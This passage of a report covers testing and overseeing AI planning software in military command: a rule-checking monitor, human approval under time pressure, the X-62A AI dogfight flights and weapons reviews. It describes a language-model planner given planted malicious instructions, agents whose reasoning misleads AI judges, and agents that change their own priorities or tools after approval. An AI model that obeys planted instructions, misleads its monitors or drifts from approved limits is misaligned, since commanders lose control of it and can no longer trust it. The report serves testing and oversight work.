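| All three, with presumed violations referred to an officer | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, with presumed violations refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
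| Each request checked without memory | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The monitor referred the single successful case in the fourth row instead of refusing it, so an attentive officer could still have stopped it.

A larger test measured how the monitor affects a mission. In 400 simulated episodes, a scripted planner tried to evacuate an urgent casualty quickly and send the casualty's record to a medical facility. The script did not include the rules for sharing records. Without the monitor, the planner delivered every record but broke the rules in 77 percent of episodes. With the monitor, it never broke the rules and delivered 85 percent of the records. In the 60 episodes it abandoned, it could not reach any facility allowed to have the record, so the monitor was correct to refuse. After most refusals, the planner found a permitted alternative.

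The researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. They also tried a small language model as the planner, but ran only 12 episodes in each condition. When given planted malicious instructions, the model broke the rules in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it.

Randomly generated missions revealed a fault that the handwritten ones had not revealed. The monitor refused one type of legitimate request in 33 out of 33 missions because two parts of the program recorded the same permission under different names. The researchers fixed the fault. More generally, they found that a monitor protects a mission only if every action that matters passes through it.

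For the truck plan, the monitor could keep the jammer off until an officer records permission to use it. It could also warn the staff if the reserve hasn't moved by the time the two companies have to attack.

### Approval in a hurry

The plan reaches the commander at one in the morning, with an hour to spare. The commander can ask questions that the other checks leave open, such as whether the bridge is worth the danger to four drivers. The commander also needs a way to reach the drivers to stop the operation later. The jammer that blocks the defenders' radios may also block the recall order, so the staff adds a green flare as a backup signal.

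An hour is enough to check one plan. But if the software offers ten and an officer needs two minutes to check each, the checks take 20 minutes, slightly longer than people in DASH 3 took to produce their own courses of action. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one officer would need almost 17 hours to look at one tool's output, so an officer who has to keep up with the software will end up approving plans without reading them.

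A high approval rate doesn't show whether approval has become routine. Richard and colleagues note that approvals also rise when a system becomes more reliable. If 97 of 100 plans are sound, a careful officer approves 97 and an officer who reads nothing approves 100. Exercises can distinguish the two officers by including plans with known faults. The careful officer should reject most of 20 such plans, while the other will approve them all. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it.

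The number of plans presented should depend on how many the staff can read. The software can generate thousands and discard most of them, as long as it sends the commander only a few that differ in important ways. The program that picks those few also needs testing.

### The X-62A

A commander can't approve each turn in a dogfight, so air forces have to build limits into the software and test whether it stays within them. The best-documented example is the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

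The software came from the DARPA program that had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. According to Defense News, the simulated agents had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The team had to add both before live dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned through billions of simulations and live flights began only after the simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe.

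The first 12 flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the agents fought simulated opponents while the aircraft stayed within real airspace boundaries. Engineers used the flights to find differences between simulated and real flight, and could revise an agent and fly it again within hours. The aircraft also had a safety trip system that takes control from the software if the aircraft passes a preset limit.

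In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Over two weeks, its agents progressed from defensive flying to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, which is just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

The two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the software but never had to take over. Defense News counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, though Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. The Air Force reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

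These flights are good evidence that learned software can fight a real opponent while obeying safety rules, but there were too few to establish that it will almost always do so. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true takeover rate as high as 13 percent per flight. The software kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same version.

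The flights also left out the most dangerous part of the simulated dogfights, the close passes. In AlphaDogfight, the winning program sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. The X-62A stayed at least 2,000 feet away, well outside the 500-foot minimum in Air Force training rules.

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials cited national security in refusing to say how often the software won. Without those figures, people can't compare win rates with and without the limits to estimate how much the limits reduce the software's performance in combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the program, said that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested.

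In April 2024, there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by learned software, which Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, raised as a concern. Kohler explains that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in aircraft control systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Safety pilots provided that control on the X-62A, but an uncrewed aircraft needs another source of it.

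Later tests included Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's May 2024 flight in the X-62A and, in 2026, the infrared-guided intercepts and the agent-flown standard F-16. Successful test flights can support certification, but certification still needs a standard for how much evidence is enough.

### Weapons reviews and testing duties

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to decide, before adopting a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy also requires lawyers to review weapons before the military acquires them. They ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether its design would cause needless suffering.

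An Article 36 review can stop an unlawful weapon before it reaches any unit. It can't approve every future attack, because a lawful weapon can still hit an unlawful target. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare. A drone with software that learns might pass its review and later learn a way of fighting that the reviewers never considered. A careful state would review the new method even though the drone looks the same.

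In the United States, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic tests. The weapons must work as expected against adaptive enemies who use practical countermeasures, so testing against a scripted opponent isn't enough. They must be robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

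Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change hasn't weakened the weapon's safety features, using automated tests where feasible. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. The X-62A averaged nearly 5,000 changed lines of code per flight. A weapon in service that changed at that pace would need a very fast testing program, or its test results would soon be out of date.

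The update ordered in June 2026 may have changed these duties. The 2023 text doesn't cover the battalion's planner, because it isn't a weapon. But a bad recommendation from the planner could kill more people than a faulty drone, so the battalion has good reason to test it in similar ways.

### What tests can establish about AI agents

The planning software now reaching commands is especially hard to test because much of it consists of AI agents that choose their own steps and tools. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight when it launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues, working with the research organisation Arcadia Impact, asked whether existing tests could fulfil such a promise. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that the practices rely on eight assumptions,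 all of which AI agents weaken.

| What the tests assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into types and try a few of each | The agent builds new sequences of actions |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The system's connections to other systems stay fixed | It can gain tools or other agents after approval |
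| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small differences grow from step to step |
| Test results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays the same | The agent can change its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents' outputs can conflict when combined |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | It may be too opaque, fast or changeable |

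Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack may look like the same type of action. If testers try only the repair unit, they won't discover that the software sometimes leaves the attack without a screen an hour before it starts. Tests can also miss conflicts between plans. One agent's supply plan and another's strike plan might each be sound but assume that the same trucks are in different places, and neither agent's own tests would reveal this.

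The assumptions fail more for some planners than for others. The review excludes simple rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning. A fixed equilibrium solver that picks from a numbered list is much easier to test than an agent that can search databases, store information from earlier work and call on other agents.

Little public evidence therefore supports broad claims such as "this system is safe for command." Richard and colleagues think four narrower kinds of claim can be defended if the methods behind them mature.

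A force can claim that it has tested the system for a particular role under stated conditions, such as planning river crossings for one battalion, and that it knows how much the system's behaviour normally varies from run to run. It can also claim that evaluators will recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final plan looks acceptable, and that software checks certain dangerous actions against exact rules before they happen, as the medical-flight monitor did.

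Testing the last claim takes many runs. Suppose engineers give the planner the same problem 100 times, resetting its memory each time, and it recommends the ford 30 times. A month later, in another 100 runs, it recommends the ford 60 times. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large, so something has probably changed. If the planner uses mixed strategies, engineers should compare the results with the probabilities it is supposed to use.

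Evaluators often use another AI model to judge long records of an agent's steps, but the agent's written reasoning can mislead the judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing that reasoning, while leaving the agent's actions the same, raised the judges' false-positive rate by as much as 90 percent. They recommend using such judges to find cases worth examining, not to certify a system.

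The review has important limits. Secret programs may have solved some of these problems, and the researchers inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work, not from field tests. Many of the proposed remedies have never been tried in military command. The researchers also did not assess ways to restore effective human supervision, which they call the largest gap.

Richard and colleagues recommend dealing with any remaining uncertainty by setting conditions under which an approval expires and naming someone responsible for it. The battalion's planner might lose its approval after 30 days, or as soon as anyone connects it to a new database. A named officer would then have to order new tests before the staff could use it again.
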